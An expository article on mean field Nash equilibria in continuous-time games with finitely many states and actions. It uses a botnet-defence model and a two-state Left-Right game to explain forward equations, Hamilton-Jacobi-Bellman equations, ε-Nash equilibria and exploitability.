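# Mean field Nash equilibria in continuous-time games with finitely many states and actions

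## Many agents moving between a few states

A mean field game models a very large population of agents who each pursue their own reward and are affected by the others only through the fraction of agents in each state. In the finite-state, continuous-time version, every agent is in one of a few states, chooses among a few actions, and jumps between states at random times. A mean field Nash equilibrium is a rule of behaviour that is best for one agent when everybody else follows it. *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games* (Thöni, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) lists traffic routing, epidemics, financial markets and cybersecurity among the applications.

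A botnet is a network of computers that a criminal, the herder, controls remotely through malicious software without the owners' knowledge. *Mean-field-game model for Botnet defense in Cyber-security* (Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan, 2015) models the owners' decisions about defence. Each computer is either defended or unprotected, and either infected or susceptible, which gives four states. The owner can keep the present level of protection or switch it, and a switch takes effect after a random delay. Defence costs k_D per unit of time and infection costs k_I per unit of time. The owner wants to minimise the total cost, which is equivalent to maximising its negative.

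Computers are infected partly by the herder's direct attacks and partly by other infected computers. The second source makes this a game, because the benefit of paying the fee depends on how many other computers are infected. That number depends on what their owners chose, and their choices depended in turn on what they expected everyone else to do.

Suppose someone wants an exact Nash equilibrium among the owners of 1,000 computers, meaning that no owner could do better by changing their own rule alone. Tracking every machine is infeasible, because with four states each the computers have 4^1000 joint configurations, a number with 603 digits. Since the owners are alike, each needs to know only their own state and how many of the others are in each state. Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2012), in *Continuous time finite state mean field games*, used this to write the equilibrium of the finite game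 as a system of differential equations, with one unknown for every combination of own state and counts. For 1,000 computers, that still gives about 669 million coupled equations with four states and about 3 × 10^22 with ten. The mean field version needs one value and one population fraction per state, so four states require eight equations, however many computers there are.

The exact equilibrium also depends on more information than any computer owner has. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) pointed out in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* that the standard approach requires each agent to have full information about the states and parameters of all the others.

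### Rates and waiting times

The random jumps follow a continuous-time Markov chain, a process that stays in each state for a random time before jumping and whose future depends only on its present state. Each possible jump has a transition rate, which is its probability per unit of time. *Approximately Solving Continuous-Time Mean Field Games with Finite State Spaces* (Eich, Fabian and colleagues, 2026) includes a two-state test problem, the Left-Right game, in which an agent who has chosen to change sides does so at rate 0.2. The probability that the agent jumps within a short time h is then 0.2h, up to an error that shrinks faster than h.

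The rule is accurate only when h is short. For h = 0.1 it gives a jump probability of 0.02, and the exact value is 0.0198. For h = 5 it gives 1, but the exact value is 0.63. A rate can be larger than 1 because it is not a probability.

Combining many short intervals gives a probability of e^(−0.2t) that the agent is still waiting after time t, so the waiting time is exponentially distributed with mean 1/0.2 = 5. About half of such agents have jumped by time 3.5, and about 14% are still waiting at time 10. Those 14% can expect to wait another 5 units, just like an agent who has only started waiting, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. This simplifies the theory, since an agent can decide what to do without knowing how long it has been in its state.

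When several jumps are possible, their rates add. For example, an infected, unprotected computer might recover at rate 0.2, while the defence system its owner has ordered arrives at rate 0.3. The computer then leaves its state at rate 0.5, which takes 2 units of time on average. The probability that the first change is a recovery is 0.2/0.5, or 40%.

The rate at which an agent changes state can also depend on the states of the other agents. In the botnet model, each infected computer infects a given susceptible one at rate β/N, where N is the number of computers and β measures how contagious the infection is. (The full model has four such constants, because defence can change both how easily a computer catches the infection and how easily it passes it on.) If a fraction y of the N computers is infected, a susceptible computer becomes infected at a total rate of Ny × β/N = βy. Dividing by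 N makes this rate depend, for a given β, only on the fraction infected and not on the size of the network.

### The empirical distribution and why it settles

The empirical distribution gives the fraction of the N agents in each state at a given moment. It is random because the agents' jumps are random, and how much it varies depends on N. In the simplest case, the agents are independent. If each is in a given state with probability p, the fraction in that state has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 1/3, the standard deviation is 0.047 at N = 100 and a tenth of that, 0.0047, at N = 10,000. The fraction will therefore usually lie between 0.24 and 0.43 with 100 agents, and between 0.324 and 0.343 with 10,000.

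The same averaging applies to movement between states. If 10,000 agents start in one state and each leaves at rate 0.2, about 198 of them leave in the first 0.1 units of time, give or take 14, so the fraction in that state drops by close to 0.02. With 100 agents, about 2 leave, give or take 1.4, and the drop could easily be zero or twice as large as expected.

Agents in a game are not independent, though, since the rates of each depend on where the others are. It is fair to ask whether the averaging survives. A stripped-down botnet is enough to see what happens. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan note that if defended and unprotected computers catch and shed the infection at the same rates, the model collapses to a single equation for the infected fraction y. With a for the rate of direct infection by the herder and ρ for the recovery rate, it reads

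dy/dt = a(1 − y) + βy(1 − y) − ρy.

The first term is the rate of infection by direct attack, the second is the rate of infection by other computers, and the third is the rate of recovery. If a = 0.05, β = 0.15 and ρ = 0.2, the infected fraction settles at y = 1/3. A susceptible computer then becomes infected at rate 0.05 + 0.15/3 = 0.1, so on average it stays clean for 10 time units and then infected for 5, and is infected a third of the time.

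In a finite network the actual fraction fluctuates around 1/3. Contagion makes these fluctuations larger than they would be for independent computers, because a chance excess of infections causes more infections. Linearising the equation around 1/3 and adding the noise of the jumps gives a standard deviation of about 0.058 at N = 100 and 0.0058 at N = 10,000, against 0.047 and 0.0047 for independent computers. Contagion therefore makes the standard deviation about a quarter larger in this example, but it still shrinks like 1/√N.

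Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan sketch the general reason. One jump changes the empirical distribution, the fractions of agents in each state, by only 1/N. As N grows, the random process of many small steps approaches a smooth deterministic path that solves a set of ordinary differential equations. This path is the mean field. A single owner who switches a defence system on or off does not change the mean field, so each owner can treat the path of the crowd as given.

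### Nash and ε-Nash equilibrium

The general idea of equilibrium goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, suppose 100 drivers choose between two identical roads, each of which takes one minute for every ten cars on it. A split of 50 and 50 is a Nash equilibrium because a driver who changed roads would take 5.1 minutes instead of 5.

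An ε-Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A split of 52 and 48 drivers is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.3 minutes, since a driver on the busier road takes 5.2 minutes and would take 4.9 after switching to the other.

The margin ε in an ε-Nash equilibrium is meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every strategy profile is a 1-Nash equilibrium. A small ε means that no player can gain much by deviating alone, but it does not guarantee that the strategies are close to those of any exact equilibrium.

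Nash's theorem guarantees that a game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomise, but finding one can be hard. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, studied games in which the players' joint actions move a common state from round to round, and looked for equilibria in which strategies depend only on the current state. They showed that computing such an equilibrium to high precision is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by an argument that amounts to following a path through an exponentially large graph until it ends. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and no known algorithm solves one in polynomial time.

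Accepting an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty in general. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, if a conjecture called PPAD-ETH holds, then for every fixed ε below 1 there is a number of players at which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in every game with payoffs between 0 and 1. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a preprint refuting the similarly named Exponential Time Hypothesis with a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT. Deng and colleagues point out that these results do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, whose original wording allows for savings of the size those algorithms achieve.

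These worst-case results do not show that the botnet game is hard. The games in the 2026 construction have a fixed number of players and a growing number of actions, which is roughly the reverse of the botnet game, with its many players and few actions. But the games in the construction are symmetric, so having identical players is not enough to make equilibria easy to find.

The mean field approach relies on each player having little effect on the population. We look for a policy that is a best response to the mean field it produces, then give that policy to all N real agents. They are not quite in equilibrium, because the real population fluctuates around the mean field. But mathematicians have proved in many settings that the policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium among them, with ε tending to 0 as N grows. *Corruption and botnet defense* (2016), which extends the botnet model to several kinds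 of defence, relies on a result of this sort.

### Where these games come from

Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players, none of whom has any weight individually. Under a restriction on the payoffs, Schmeidler also found an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Roughly, where a single player would have to take an action with probability one third, a third of the players can take it. Each player in this model chooses only once. Huang and colleagues remarked in 2006 that most work on games with large populations still rested on such static models.

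Huang and colleagues studied agents that move by diffusion through continuous states, such as positions on a line. The central step in their paper is to find a behaviour of the mass and a set of individual strategies such that the strategies are optimal given that behaviour and together produce it. They called this the Nash certainty equivalence principle. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, arrived at the same idea independently. They chose the term now in use, "mean field", by analogy with statistical mechanics, where physicists replace the pull of many particles by one average field. In a 2006 note, Lasry and Lions had already derived the limiting equations from the Nash equilibria of N players.

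The finite-state versions followed within a few years. Olivier Guéant's 2009 doctoral thesis models a labour market with two sectors, in which each worker chooses which sector to work in. Gomes and colleagues studied finite-state games first in discrete time, then in continuous time. In their continuous-time model, each agent chooses its jump rates from a continuous range and incurs a penalty that rises ever more steeply with those rates, which guarantees exactly one best response to any given crowd.

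An owner who can only switch or not switch has no such range, so the guarantee no longer holds. Neumann (2019), in *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space*, showed that this problem extends beyond the botnet model. In any game of the type studied there, with finitely many states and actions, either two actions are equally good for some makeup of the population, or the best action never depends on the other agents, which makes the game trivial. Researchers who had earlier applied such games to botnets, corruption and labour markets had each built their own tools to handle these ties. In 2016, Josu Doncel, Nicolas Gast and Bruno Gaujal started from finite action sets and let the agents randomise, and Neumann's work builds on their model.

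## Writing down the game and defining the equilibrium

A game of this kind consists of a finite set X of states, a finite set U of actions, transition rates Λ, a running reward r, a terminal reward q, an initial distribution μ_0 and a horizon T. Yan, Aydın and Başar (2026) use the same components in *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games*, but they minimise costs, so their cost functions are −r and −q.

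Λ(x, x', u, μ) is the transition rate from x to x' for an agent taking action u when the population distribution is μ. It is nonnegative when x' ≠ x. By convention, Λ(x, x, u, μ) is minus the total rate of leaving x, so Λ(x, x', u, μ) summed over all x' is zero. With this convention, a single sum can count both arrivals and departures.

The running reward r(x, u, μ) accrues per unit of time, so an agent who spends 3 units of time in a state with reward −0.8 collects −2.4. An agent receives the terminal reward q(x) once, at time T. Gomes and colleagues let the terminal reward also depend on the final population distribution.

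The Left-Right game of Eich and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand.

| Ingredient | Symbol | Left-Right game |
|---|---|---|
| States | X | L (left) and R (right) |
| Actions | U | stay and change |
| Transition rates | Λ | 0.2 to the other side under change, 0 under stay |
| Running reward | r | −2μ(L) in L, −μ(R) in R |
| Terminal reward | q | 0 |
| Initial distribution | μ_0 | μ_0(L) = 0.4, μ_0(R) = 0.6 |
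| Horizon | T | 50 |

Crowding lowers an agent's reward, and a crowd of a given size lowers it twice as much on the left as on the right. At the start, the reward per unit of time is −0.8 in L and −0.6 in R. Switching sides carries no penalty, but agents have to wait to switch.

### From N agents to the forward equation

A policy π gives the probability π_t(u|x) that an agent in state x takes action u at time t. In the N-agent game of Cecchin and Fischer (2017), in *Probabilistic approach to finite state mean field games*, the agents draw their starting states independently from μ_0. With 1,000 agents in the Left-Right game, about 400 would start on the left, give or take 15. An agent in state x who follows π then jumps to another state x' within a short time h with probability

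h Σ_u π_t(u|x) Λ(x, x', u, μ_t^N) + o(h),

where μ_t^N is the empirical distribution and o(h) is an error that shrinks faster than h. The agents affect one another only through μ_t^N. Eich and colleagues count all N agents in it, whereas Gomes and colleagues take N + 1 agents and let each respond to the other N. The two fractions differ by at most 1/N, so the choice makes no difference in the limit.

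The sum over u means that an agent who randomises jumps at the average of the rates. An agent on the left who gives stay and change probability one half each leaves at rate 0.1. To achieve this in practice, the agent has to redraw its action often. If it tossed a coin once and kept to the result, it would have a 43% chance of leaving by time 10, compared with 63% at a constant rate of 0.1.

For an infinite population, the jump probabilities become flows. During a short time h, the fraction of the population that moves from x' to x is h μ_t(x') times the average jump rate. Adding the arrivals in x and subtracting the departures gives the forward equation:

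dμ_t(x)/dt = Σ_x' Σ_u μ_t(x') π_t(u|x') Λ(x', x, u, μ_t).

The term with x' = x is negative and accounts for the departures. Gomes and colleagues call this the Kolmogorov equation. Eich and colleagues and Yan and colleagues call it the master equation, a name that other authors in the field give to a different equation, whose unknown is a function of the population distribution. In the Left-Right game it reads

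dμ_t(L)/dt = 0.2 [μ_t(R) π_t(change|R) − μ_t(L) π_t(change|L)].

If everyone stays put, μ_t(L) remains at 0.4. Under the "go right" policy, where agents on the left try to leave and agents on the right stay, μ_t(L) = 0.4e^(−0.2t).

For the game to be well defined, a policy must produce exactly one mean field. The usual way to guarantee this is to assume that the rates are Lipschitz continuous in μ, meaning that a change of size d in the population distribution changes each rate by at most a fixed multiple of d. If two paths start at the same μ_0 and solve the forward equation for the same policy, then under this condition they separate no faster than a constant times the distance between them. That distance is zero at the start, so it stays zero and the two paths are the same.

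An agent may switch abruptly from one action to another, which puts a kink in the path. Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, use Carathéodory's theorem to show that a solution still exists. Yan and colleagues point out that the solution also remains a probability distribution. The total stays at 1 because each state's transition rates add up to zero, and no fraction becomes negative because agents cannot leave an empty state.

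Without the Lipschitz condition, the forward equation can have more than one solution from the same starting point, as an artificial epidemic shows. Let y be the infected fraction, suppose that nobody recovers, and let each susceptible agent catch the infection at rate √y. The forward equation is dy/dt = (1 − y)√y. If nobody is infected at the start, one solution is y = 0 for all t. Another is y = tanh²(t/2), which reaches 21% by time 1. The Lipschitz condition fails because the square root, although continuous, is infinitely steep at zero. The ordinary infection rate βy is Lipschitz. A hard capacity limit also violates the condition, because the rate jumps at the threshold. An example is a server that accepts jobs at full rate until 80% of its places are taken and then accepts none. A modeller who wants to use the standard theory has to smooth the jump.

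### The reward of a deviator

Suppose the whole crowd follows π and one agent, the deviator, follows π̂. The crowd's policy determines the mean field μ. Let p_t(x) be the probability that the deviator is in state x at time t, with p_0 = μ_0. It satisfies

dp_t(x)/dt = Σ_x' Σ_u p_t(x') π̂_t(u|x') Λ(x', x, u, μ_t).

This looks like the forward equation, but the rates depend on the crowd's distribution μ and not on p. A deviator in an epidemic catches the infection at a rate set by the infected fraction of the crowd, however careful the deviator is. The expected total reward of the deviator is

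J(π̂, π) = ∫_0^T Σ_x Σ_u p_t(x) π̂_t(u|x) r(x, u, μ_t) dt + Σ_x p_T(x) q(x).

A mean field Nash equilibrium is a policy π* such that J(π*, π*) ≥ J(π̂, π*) for every policy π̂.

The following table gives J in the Left-Right game when the crowd and the deviator each either stay put or go right.

| | Crowd stays | Crowd goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Deviator stays | −34.0 | −30.4 |
| Deviator goes right | −30.4 | −47.2 |

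If everyone stays, the reward is −0.8 in L and −0.6 in R throughout. A player who also stays expects 50 × (0.4 × (−0.8) + 0.6 × (−0.6)) = −34. Going right instead would gain them 3.6, so staying is not an equilibrium. If everyone goes right, R becomes crowded, its reward falls towards −1, and everyone ends up with −47.2. A player would then gain 16.8 by staying, so going right is not an equilibrium either.

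The gain of 3.6 assumes that the fraction of the crowd on the left stays at 40% when the deviator leaves. Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, state the general assumption that no single player influences the population distribution. This is exact only for an infinite population. Among 100 agents, one agent moving from left to right lowers the fraction on the left by 0.01, which raises the reward rate of everyone still there by 0.02.

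Many authors write the definition in two parts, as conditions on a pair (π*, μ*):

- **Optimality:** π* maximises one agent's expected reward when the population follows μ*.
- **Consistency:** μ* is the mean field that results when everyone follows π*.

Carmona and Wang (2018), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Extended Finite State Mean Field Games*, and Cecchin and Fischer both use this form. It is equivalent to the definition through J because the forward equation has only one solution for each policy. Consistency therefore means that μ* is the mean field already used in J(·, π*), and optimality means that π* maximises J(·, π*). The pair is useful because the mean field alone may not identify the policy. For example, if two actions are equally good and lead to the same jumps, agents can choose either without changing μ*.

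The agent first optimises, taking μ* as given, and we then check that the result reproduces μ*. Thöni and colleagues contrast this with mean field control, in which a single decision maker controls the mean field. Such a planner would maximise J(π, π), and so would compare only the diagonal entries of the table. Between these two policies, the planner would have everyone stay, because that yields −34 rather than −47.2. Each agent would then do better by going right.

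### Optimal from the start or from everywhere

Eich et al. and Doncel et al. judge a policy by its expected reward from the initial distribution. Yan et al. use a stricter definition, which requires that for every time t and every state x, an agent in state x at time t cannot do better than by continuing with π*.

The two versions agree at every state and time where there are agents. Suppose that a fraction p of the population is in state x at time t, and that continuing with π* from there earns d less than the best alternative. An agent could plan at time 0 to follow π* until t and switch to the alternative if it is then in x. This would raise its expected reward by pd. If π* is optimal from the start, pd must be zero, so d is zero whenever p is positive but can be positive when p is zero.

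*MF-OMO* (2022), which turns discrete-time mean field games into optimisation problems, has the same gap. It recovers the policy in each state by dividing the fraction of the population taking each action there by the fraction in that state. In an empty state this would mean dividing by zero, so it allows any action probabilities there.

In continuous time, once a state is occupied it never empties completely, because agents leave it at a bounded rate. The definitions can therefore differ only at states that have been empty since the start. The Left-Right game has no such states. Even if everyone on the left tries to leave the whole time, a fraction 0.4e^(−10), about 0.00002, is still there at time 50.

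The two definitions differ if we add a third state that pays −10, which nobody starts in and nobody can gain by entering, and let agents leave it by choosing to change. A policy of staying in that state forever can be part of an equilibrium in the weaker sense but not in the stricter one. What players would do in situations that never arise cannot deter anyone here, as it can in many games, because the crowd does not react to one agent. We can therefore replace the policy at the empty states by a best response without changing the mean field, so every equilibrium in the weaker sense yields one in the stricter sense. Eich and colleagues state the weaker definition, but their method for computing an optimal policy chooses a best action in every state.

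### Local and informed policies

The policies so far have been local, meaning that an agent's action probabilities depend only on its own state and the time, as in "go right until time 0.67". An informed policy can also depend on the current empirical distribution. An example is "go right while more than 35% of agents are on the left", which an agent can follow only if it knows the fraction of agents on the left.

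In the mean field limit the two rules do the same thing. If everyone starts by going right, the fraction on the left is 0.4e^(−0.2t), which falls to 35% at time 0.67. An agent who knows this path in advance can therefore use the time instead of the count. With 100 agents, the fraction reaches 35% at a random time, so the two rules differ.

An agent facing a given mean field also gains nothing by remembering its own past. *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (2016) proves that, in discrete time, policies that depend only on the agent's current state and the time achieve the same best value as those that use its full history. The same reasoning applies in continuous time, since the current state and the time already determine the best value the agent can achieve from then on. Carmona and Wang accordingly allow history-dependent strategies in their continuous-time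 game and still prove that an equilibrium exists.

With finitely many agents, information about the others does matter, because a local policy can follow the population's expected course but cannot respond when the actual population departs from that course. Doncel and colleagues note that if all the others use informed policies, a player with full information has a best response that is also informed, so the player needs to know only the current empirical distribution of the others.

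Local policies are much simpler than informed ones. For the Left-Right game, a local policy consists of two functions of time, one for each side. An informed policy for 100 agents needs 200 such functions, because an agent on either side may see anywhere from 0 to 99 of the others on the left. Agents who cannot observe the population must use a local policy. Informed policies suit smaller groups in which everyone can see how the others are distributed. They also let the group respond to one agent's deviation, which allows some equilibria with no counterpart in the mean field game.

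Informed policies are useful even in an infinite population, because a mean field Nash equilibrium is defined for one initial distribution. A policy computed for μ_0(L) = 0.4 need not be an equilibrium if 90% of agents start on the left. Höfer and colleagues define a mean field Markov perfect equilibrium as an informed policy that is optimal from every time, state and population distribution, provided the rest of the population uses it too. One such policy gives an equilibrium for every initial distribution, but it is harder to find. The equation for its value has the whole population distribution as a variable, and in continuous time its solution can develop singularities before the horizon.

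### Fixed actions or freely chosen rates

In the model of Gomes and colleagues, agents choose their jump rates at a cost instead of choosing from a list of actions. In one of their examples, jumping at rate a costs a²/2 per unit of time. If moving to the other state would improve an agent's future reward by g, the agent maximises ag − a²/2, and the best rate is a = g. An agent with 0.1 to gain therefore leaves at rate 0.1, and an agent with nothing to gain stays.

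In the Left-Right game, leaving at the full rate of 0.2 is optimal if leaving brings any gain, and staying is optimal if leaving brings any loss. When the gain is zero, every rate between 0 and 0.2 is equally good. Randomising lets an agent achieve the intermediate rates, but it does not remove the tie, because the expected reward is linear in the probabilities. The cost a²/2 removes the tie because it curves upwards. More generally, Cecchin and Fischer show that there is a single best control at each moment if the possible controls form a convex set, the rates are linear in the control up to a constant, and the running cost is strictly convex in the control.

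A unique best response that varies smoothly makes the mathematics easier, but the cost curve may not describe anything real. An owner who can switch a defence system on or off has two options, and one can look up the system's fee. There may be no obvious way to measure what it would cost the owner to switch at rate 0.3 instead of 0.2. Freely chosen rates make more sense for something like job search, where people can vary their effort and extra effort becomes harder to supply. If the choices are discrete, it seems better to keep the finite set of actions and let agents randomise over ties, as Neumann and Doncel and colleagues do.

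### Rates that depend on the crowd

In the Left-Right game, other agents affect the reward in each state but not the transition rates, so the forward equation is linear in μ for a given policy. In the epidemic game of Eich and colleagues, other agents do affect the transition rates. Susceptible agents outside quarantine become infected at rate 5μ(I), where μ(I) is the infected fraction, and infected agents recover at rate 0.2. The game starts with 1% infected, so the infection rate is initially 0.05, or once in 20 units of time on average. If 20% are infected, the rate is 1.

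Doncel and colleagues argue that earlier finite-state models, in which players fully controlled their own transition rates, could not represent infection or congestion. In those applications the effect of an agent's action depends on the crowd, so a model that leaves this out describes a different problem. Including this dependence makes the forward equation nonlinear and leaves fewer results to draw on. For example, *MF-OMO* lists several convergence results for discrete-time algorithms that assume the crowd does not affect transition probabilities.

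Carmona and Wang let the rates and rewards depend on the distribution of agents' actions as well as their states. This would suit a market in which the price depends on how many people are selling at that moment. It also complicates the consistency condition, because an equilibrium must then reproduce the distributions of both actions and states.

### A finite horizon or discounting

With a finite horizon, the best action can depend on how much time is left. In the Left-Right game, an agent with one unit of time remaining has only an 18% chance of changing sides before the end, even if it tries throughout. A finite horizon is the natural choice when the game has an end date, or when the final state itself carries a reward or penalty. In the epidemic game, which lasts 10 units of time, agents who are infected at the end receive an additional penalty of 35.

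For an activity with no end date, Neumann and Doncel et al. use an infinite horizon and multiply the reward rate at time t by e^(−βt), where β > 0 is the discount rate. The expected reward is the same as if each agent stopped collecting rewards at an exponentially distributed random time with mean 1/β. With β = 0.1, rewards after time 50 carry less than 1% of the total weight. Because there is no final time, an agent has a constant best response if the crowd's distribution is constant. Stationary equilibria are therefore usually studied with discounted rewards.

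An infinite horizon makes the problem harder if the population is still changing, because the unknown path never ends. Yan and colleagues describe the calculation as generally intractable and bound the error from using a long finite horizon instead. They also include discounting in the finite-horizon game. With a high enough discount rate, they obtain a condition for solving the regularised game by iteration that does not become stricter as the horizon T grows.

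## Finding the best response to a given crowd

To check whether a policy is an equilibrium, we need to know the most that one agent can earn against the mean field the policy produces. Given the path μ_t, the agent faces a Markov decision process, which has a single decision maker. The standard way to solve it is to work backward from the end.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

Let V_t(x) be the greatest expected reward that an agent in state x at time t can still collect. At the horizon only the terminal reward is left, so V_T(x) = q(x).

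For earlier times, suppose the agent takes action u for a short time h and behaves optimally afterwards. It collects about h r(x, u, μ_t), and it jumps to another state x' with probability of about h Λ(x, x', u, μ_t). Choosing the best u gives

V_t(x) = max_u [h r(x, u, μ_t) + V_{t+h}(x) + h Σ_x' Λ(x, x', u, μ_t) V_{t+h}(x')] + o(h).

As in the forward equation, the term with x' = x accounts for departures. Now subtract V_{t+h}(x) from both sides, divide by h and let h go to zero. The result is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation,

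−dV_t(x)/dt = max_u Q_t(x, u), with V_T(x) = q(x),

where the action value Q is

Q_t(x, u) = r(x, u, μ_t) + Σ_x' Λ(x, x', u, μ_t) V_t(x').

Eich and colleagues go through the same short step for a game in which agents also earn a reward for randomising.

Because the rates out of each state sum to zero, the sum in Q equals the rate of each jump times the resulting change in value, V_t(x') − V_t(x), added up over all jumps. In the epidemic game, for example, an agent who is infected at the end loses 35. Just before the end, a susceptible agent outside quarantine becomes infected at rate 5μ(I) and would lose 35 as a result. If the agent loses 2 per unit of time in quarantine but cannot be infected there, it is better off in quarantine when 5μ(I) × 35 is greater than 2, which is when more than about 1.1% of the crowd is infected.

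In discrete-time reinforcement learning, Q usually stands for a total reward, but here it is a reward per unit of time. The total from taking u for a time h and acting optimally afterwards is

V_t(x) + h [Q_t(x, u) − max_u' Q_t(x, u')] + o(h).

As h shrinks, this total approaches V_t(x) for every action, so its limit is no use for comparing actions. We can compare them using the bracket instead, which is zero for a best action and, for any other action, is minus the rate at which the agent loses value. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) defines a similar rate for an arbitrary policy, as the first-order change in value when an agent holds one action briefly and then returns to the policy.

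### Solving the equation backward

Each state has one differential equation. If no entry of V changes by more than d, no Q changes by more than 2d times the highest total rate at which an agent can leave a state. In the Left-Right game, this bound is 0.4d. The maximum over actions has the same bound, so the equations are Lipschitz in V and have exactly one solution ending at q. Cecchin and Fischer use this argument to show that a solution exists.

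The procedure for a given μ is short:

1. Set V_T(x) = q(x) in every state.
2. At time t, compute Q_t(x, u) for every state and action, and record an action with the highest value in each state.
3. Set V_{t−h}(x) = V_t(x) + h max_u Q_t(x, u), and repeat from step 2 until time 0.

The recorded actions are a best response, up to the error from using steps of length h. Eich and colleagues use a more accurate stepping rule, the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, with steps of 0.01, which gives 5,000 steps for the Left-Right game. Working backward avoids searching through every policy. A game with four states and two actions has 16 ways to assign actions to states at each step, and so 16^5000 policies over 5,000 steps, but the procedure only compares two numbers in each of the four states at each step.

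We can solve the Left-Right game by hand if we assume that everyone else stays put, so that μ_t(L) = 0.4 for all 50 units of time. Let D_t = V_t(R) − V_t(L) be the advantage of being on the right. The action values are as follows.

| State | Stay | Change |
|---|---|---|
| L | −0.8 | −0.8 + 0.2D_t |
| R | −0.6 | −0.6 − 0.2D_t |

As long as D_t is positive, the best action is to change in L and to stay in R. Then −dV_t(L)/dt = −0.8 + 0.2D_t and −dV_t(R)/dt = −0.6, and subtracting gives dD_t/dt = 0.2D_t − 0.2. With D_T = 0, the solution is

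D_t = 1 − e^(−0.2(T−t)).

This is positive at every time before T, as we assumed, so leaving L is always best.

Long before the end, being on the right is worth almost exactly 1 more than being on the left. An agent on the right earns 0.2 more per unit of time, and an agent trying to leave the left needs 5 units on average, so it misses out on 0.2 × 5 = 1. With one unit of time left, the advantage is only 0.18, but trying to leave is free, so the agent should still try. If there were a fee of 0.1 per unit of time for trying to change sides, agents on the left should stop trying 2.5 units before the end.

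### Why no other policy does better

We used the short-step argument to derive the equation from the value function. To show that the procedure works, we have to start from a solution of the equation and prove that nobody can earn more.

Let a deviator follow any policy π̂ against the crowd, and let p_t(x) be its probability of being in state x. By the product rule and the differential equation for p_t,

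d/dt Σ_x p_t(x) V_t(x) = Σ_x p_t(x) [dV_t(x)/dt + Σ_u π̂_t(u|x) Σ_x' Λ(x, x', u, μ_t) V_t(x')].

This is Dynkin's formula, which gives the expected change in any function of time and state along a random path. Since V solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, we can replace dV_t(x)/dt by −max_u Q_t(x, u). The sum over x' is Q_t(x, u) − r(x, u, μ_t). Integrating from 0 to T and rearranging gives

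J(π̂, π) = Σ_x μ_0(x) V_0(x) − ∫_0^T Σ_x p_t(x) [max_u Q_t(x, u) − Σ_u π̂_t(u|x) Q_t(x, u)] dt.

The bracket is never negative, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. So no policy can earn more than Σ_x μ_0(x) V_0(x), and a policy that always takes a maximising action earns exactly that. The same calculation, started at a later time t in state x, shows that V_t(x) is the most an agent can earn from there.

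Gomes and colleagues prove optimality in this way for agents who choose their own jump rates, provided the rates vary continuously in time. Their proof doesn't cover games with finitely many actions, where a best response may switch abruptly. Cecchin and Fischer require only that policies be measurable in time, and their form of Dynkin's formula also holds for randomised controls that depend on the agent's past. Randomising, like using memory, gains an agent nothing against a given crowd, and *Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria* (2014) proves the same for a single decision maker with no crowd.

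The upper bound does not actually require V. Take any smooth function W with W_T(x) ≥ q(x) and

−dW_t(x)/dt ≥ r(x, u, μ_t) + Σ_x' Λ(x, x', u, μ_t) W_t(x')

for every state and action. The same steps show that no deviator can earn more than Σ_x μ_0(x) W_0(x). If π earns that much against its own mean field, it is an equilibrium, and W is the proof. *Continuous-time mean field games* (2025) develops this idea for agents that diffuse through continuous states, where the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation may have no smooth solution. There the function that serves as proof has to agree with the true value only where the crowd actually goes. With a handful of states it is usually easier just to solve for V.

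### Measuring how far a policy falls short

Now let the deviator follow π, like everyone else. Then p_t = μ_t, and the integral is the difference between the best possible reward and what π earns. In other words, it is the exploitability of π:

∫_0^T Σ_x μ_t(x) [max_u Q_t(x, u) − Σ_u π_t(u|x) Q_t(x, u)] dt.

Q must be computed from the mean field that π produces. The bracket is the rate at which agents in state x lose value by following π, and μ_t(x) is the fraction of agents in that state. Computing the exploitability takes one forward pass for μ, one backward pass for V and an integral, with no search over deviations.

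Reinforcement learning researchers call the general identity behind this formula the performance difference lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) contains a closely related discrete-time result, in which a policy's extra cost equals the amount by which its action in each state is worse than the best one, added up over the states it is expected to visit.

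If everyone in the Left-Right game stays put, the crowd is the frozen one above. Agents on the left lose 0.2D_t per unit of time by not trying to leave, and agents on the right lose nothing. The exploitability is therefore

∫_0^50 0.4 × 0.2 (1 − e^(−0.2(50−t))) dt = 0.08 × 45 = 3.6,

which is the gain from going right that we found earlier by comparing total rewards. It is an average over starting positions. An agent who starts on the left could gain 9, and one who starts on the right could gain nothing.

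The weights matter too. Suppose a single agent facing this crowd goes right, except that it pauses between times 10 and 11 if it is still on the left. It has only a 5.4% chance of still being there by then, so its expected loss from the pause is 0.054 × 0.2, or about 0.011.

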